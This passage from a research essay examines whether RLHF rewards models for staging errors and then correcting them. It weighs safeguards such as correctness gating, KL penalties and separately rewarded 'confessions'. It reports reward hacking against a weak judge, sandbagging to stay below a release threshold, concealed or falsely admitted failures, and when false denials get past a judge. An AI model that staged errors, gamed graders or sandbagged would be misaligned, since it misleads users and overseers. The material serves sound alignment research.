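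Real corrections were too rare to learn from, so the researchers also constructed synthetic ones. They sampled eight replies to each question, combined every first attempt with every second attempt to get 64 pairs, and chose a balanced set of 16 replies for training. This provides many examples of corrected errors without giving the model an incentive to make the errors.

The full method averaged 71.7 across seven benchmarks, compared with 69.8 without the opening stage and 62.2 for the original model. These scores measure accuracy, not whether the model staged errors. During the opening stage, the lead of second attempts over first attempts grew. Staged errors could also produce that pattern, but the restrictions on the first attempt make this explanation unlikely.

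The method requires knowing where one attempt ends and the next begins, and whether each is right. Ding and colleagues had questions with known answers and a marker between attempts. For the Sydney reply, someone would have to mark the false sentence, which a rater who can't check facts couldn't do reliably.

### Counting bonuses only when the answer is right

A simpler safeguard is a gate, which gives bonuses for good behaviour only if the model has solved the task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on small-budget training runs, recommends gating the reward on correctness when a model exploits a reward with several parts. Verma reports a failed run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

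Giving the correction bonus only when the final answer is right would help with false corrections. If a user talks the model out of "Canberra" and it apologises and says "Sydney", the apology adds nothing to the score because the final answer is wrong. But this gate doesn't stop staged errors, which end with the right answer. If a right final answer scores 1.0 and a gracious correction adds 0.2, a reply that says "Sydney" and then corrects itself to "Canberra" scores 1.2, while one that says "Canberra" from the start scores 1.0. Ding and colleagues' premium was in effect gated already, since a corrected error got the extra 0.25 only when the second answer was right.

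To keep the model from learning to make mistakes just to correct them, the developer would also have to keep the total reward for a corrected error below the reward for an answer that was right the first time. Another option is to reward only qualities that both kinds of reply can have, such as a clear explanation.

Gating every bonus has another drawback, because a model that fails and admits it earns no more than one that fails and doesn't admit it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens when training rewards only success. They took a model of 1.5 billion parameters that already tended to admit its failures and trained it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target. Across 20 runs of the same training, the final model solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of its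 failures.

When the researchers varied only how the software split up its calculations, which slightly changes the rounding, the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 19% to 85% across 20 runs. The average was 63%, close to the starting model's 68%, so rewarding success alone did not systematically teach the model to hide failures, but it left honesty about them largely to chance. Smaller tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show such a large spread.

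Training did put some pressure against admissions, though, because an admission appears in a failed reply and training makes it less likely along with the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues found that this effect worked against admitting failure in all 517 relevant groups of replies they checked. When they shielded the admission from it in a pilot with three pairs of runs, the share of admitted failures rose by 19 points on average. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding made the results more consistent from run to run.

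A KL penalty on failed replies worked better. In 19 pairs of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings from 21% to 2%. It doesn't reward admissions of failure, so it creates no incentive to fail. But it can only preserve behavior the starting model already has, and it reduced the smaller model's accuracy.

### Rewarding the admission separately

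Another approach is to reward honesty directly, but separately from the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a separate report, called a confession. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

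*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding a model for confessing to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. The model collects the reward for reporting its bad behaviour and, unlike a real informant, also keeps whatever it gained from that behaviour.

Two features of the design discourage the model from misbehaving just to confess. An accurate report that nothing went wrong can also score well, so the model doesn't need a misdeed to report. And training applies the confession's reward only to the confession, so it can't reinforce an error in the answer. The first stage of Ding and colleagues' method likewise doesn't apply the reward to the first attempt.

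Barak and colleagues don't assume that the confession's judge is hard to fool. Suppose a programming task is so difficult that an honest solution passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time. The trick then earns more. In the confession, let d be the chance that a false denial gets past the judge and h the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission. Honesty earns more whenever

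h > d

Even if a denial succeeds half the time, the model does better by admitting it cheated, as long as the judge accepts admissions more than half the time. Barak and colleagues expect this to be common, because a model that cheated can point to the evidence, and checking a specific admission is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became less accurate at grading the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

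Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model obeyed. If the model had disobeyed in half the cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations.

Most of the missed confessions happened because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions should therefore work better for staged errors than for honest ones, but a model that stages errors might confess to the error and leave out that it already had the right answer. Barak and colleagues found a similar omission in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Confessions seemed to get worse on this test after training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below a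 score that would have prevented its release.

A false claim that an answer has no mistakes is also much harder to check than an admission of one, because the judge has to examine the whole answer. If models get better at predicting which mistakes a judge will miss, h could stay high while d rises above it.

Some models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four traits nobody had trained it to show, including inventing citations. It did so on seven or eight of the 40 questions about each trait, while two Qwen models did so on at most one question in 40. A reward for disclosure therefore has to penalise false admissions as well as false denials.

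OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The user who was told "Sydney" is no better off if only the developer reads the confession. If developers used confessions to lower the reward for the answers, confessing would again reduce the model's reward, and training would again encourage it to conceal bad behaviour.

Confession training also changes the weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could affect those answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into a small add-on, which is switched off while the model writes its main answer. The paper also summarises work by Li and co-authors, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models became more likely to admit to hidden goals in other tests. Rewarding honesty about small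 errors may therefore have wider benefits. However, Feng and colleagues found in programming tasks that directly rewarding a model for reporting failure works only while it still reports some failures.

### What developers ask of a model that has erred

Developers' published specifications favour answers that are right the first time and honesty about mistakes. In the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) says a model can reduce the impact of its errors by trying to avoid factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) include honesty in Anthropic's definition of a "broadly ethical" model and say the document plays a crucial role in training.

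A staged error conflicts with both documents because it is an avoidable factual error and misrepresents what the model knew. A plain correction is consistent with both, and these passages don't call for an effusive apology.

A written rule doesn't change what raters reward, though. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and describes a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow it. A test for staged errors would fit well in such a set.

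### How to measure the premium

A developer could measure the recovery premium with pairs of replies that have the same final content and length, where one reply begins with an error and then corrects it. Both replies in a pair should have the same tone, warm in half of the pairs and plain in the other half. The questions should cover several subjects and levels of risk, and the reply with the error should appear first in half of the comparisons.

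Some raters should see both replies side by side and others only one, because people may judge a visible flaw differently when they can see the alternative. A randomly chosen half of the raters should also get a reference source for checking facts. This is better than recruiting experts and novices, who differ in more than knowledge. Including some replies with uncorrected errors would show how often each group catches a mistake, which is q in the inequality for hidden errors.

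The number of comparisons depends on how small a preference the study needs to detect. Suppose the true preference for corrected errors is 57%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of telling it apart from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. The required number of independent comparisons is

n = [1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.57 × 0.43)]² / (0.57 − 0.50)²

n = [0.980 + 0.416]² / 0.0049 ≈ 398

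The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. About 400 comparisons would be enough for one group of raters, but detecting a 52% preference would take about 4,900.

If each rater sees only one reply, a 57% preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations between the average scores, which takes about 250 ratings of each kind of reply to detect. Showing that raters with a reference source differ from raters without one would take about 800 comparisons from each group, if one group chose the corrected error 57% of the time and the other 50%.

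These figures assume that every judgement is independent, which is not true if the same person makes several. If each rater judges ten pairs and a rater's choices have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many comparisons, or about 760 instead of 400. Estimating each type of question separately would require that many comparisons for each type. This may be worthwhile, because a negative average can hide a positive premium on harmless trivia.

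The developer can also run every pair through the reward model and any AI judges. The average difference in the reward model's scores is the extra reward the policy would get for recovering from a mistake. Comparing this difference with the raters' choices would show whether the preference came from the raters or was introduced by the reward model.

The developer can test the trained policy by asking it the same questions twice, once with room for only a short answer and once in its normal style. If it names the right capital 99% of the time in the short format but opens 4% of its normal replies with a wrong one, it is making mistakes it could have avoided. Running the same test on the model before training would show whether the longer format alone was responsible. Feng and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the test on several training runs, because a single run could happen to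 be unusually honest.
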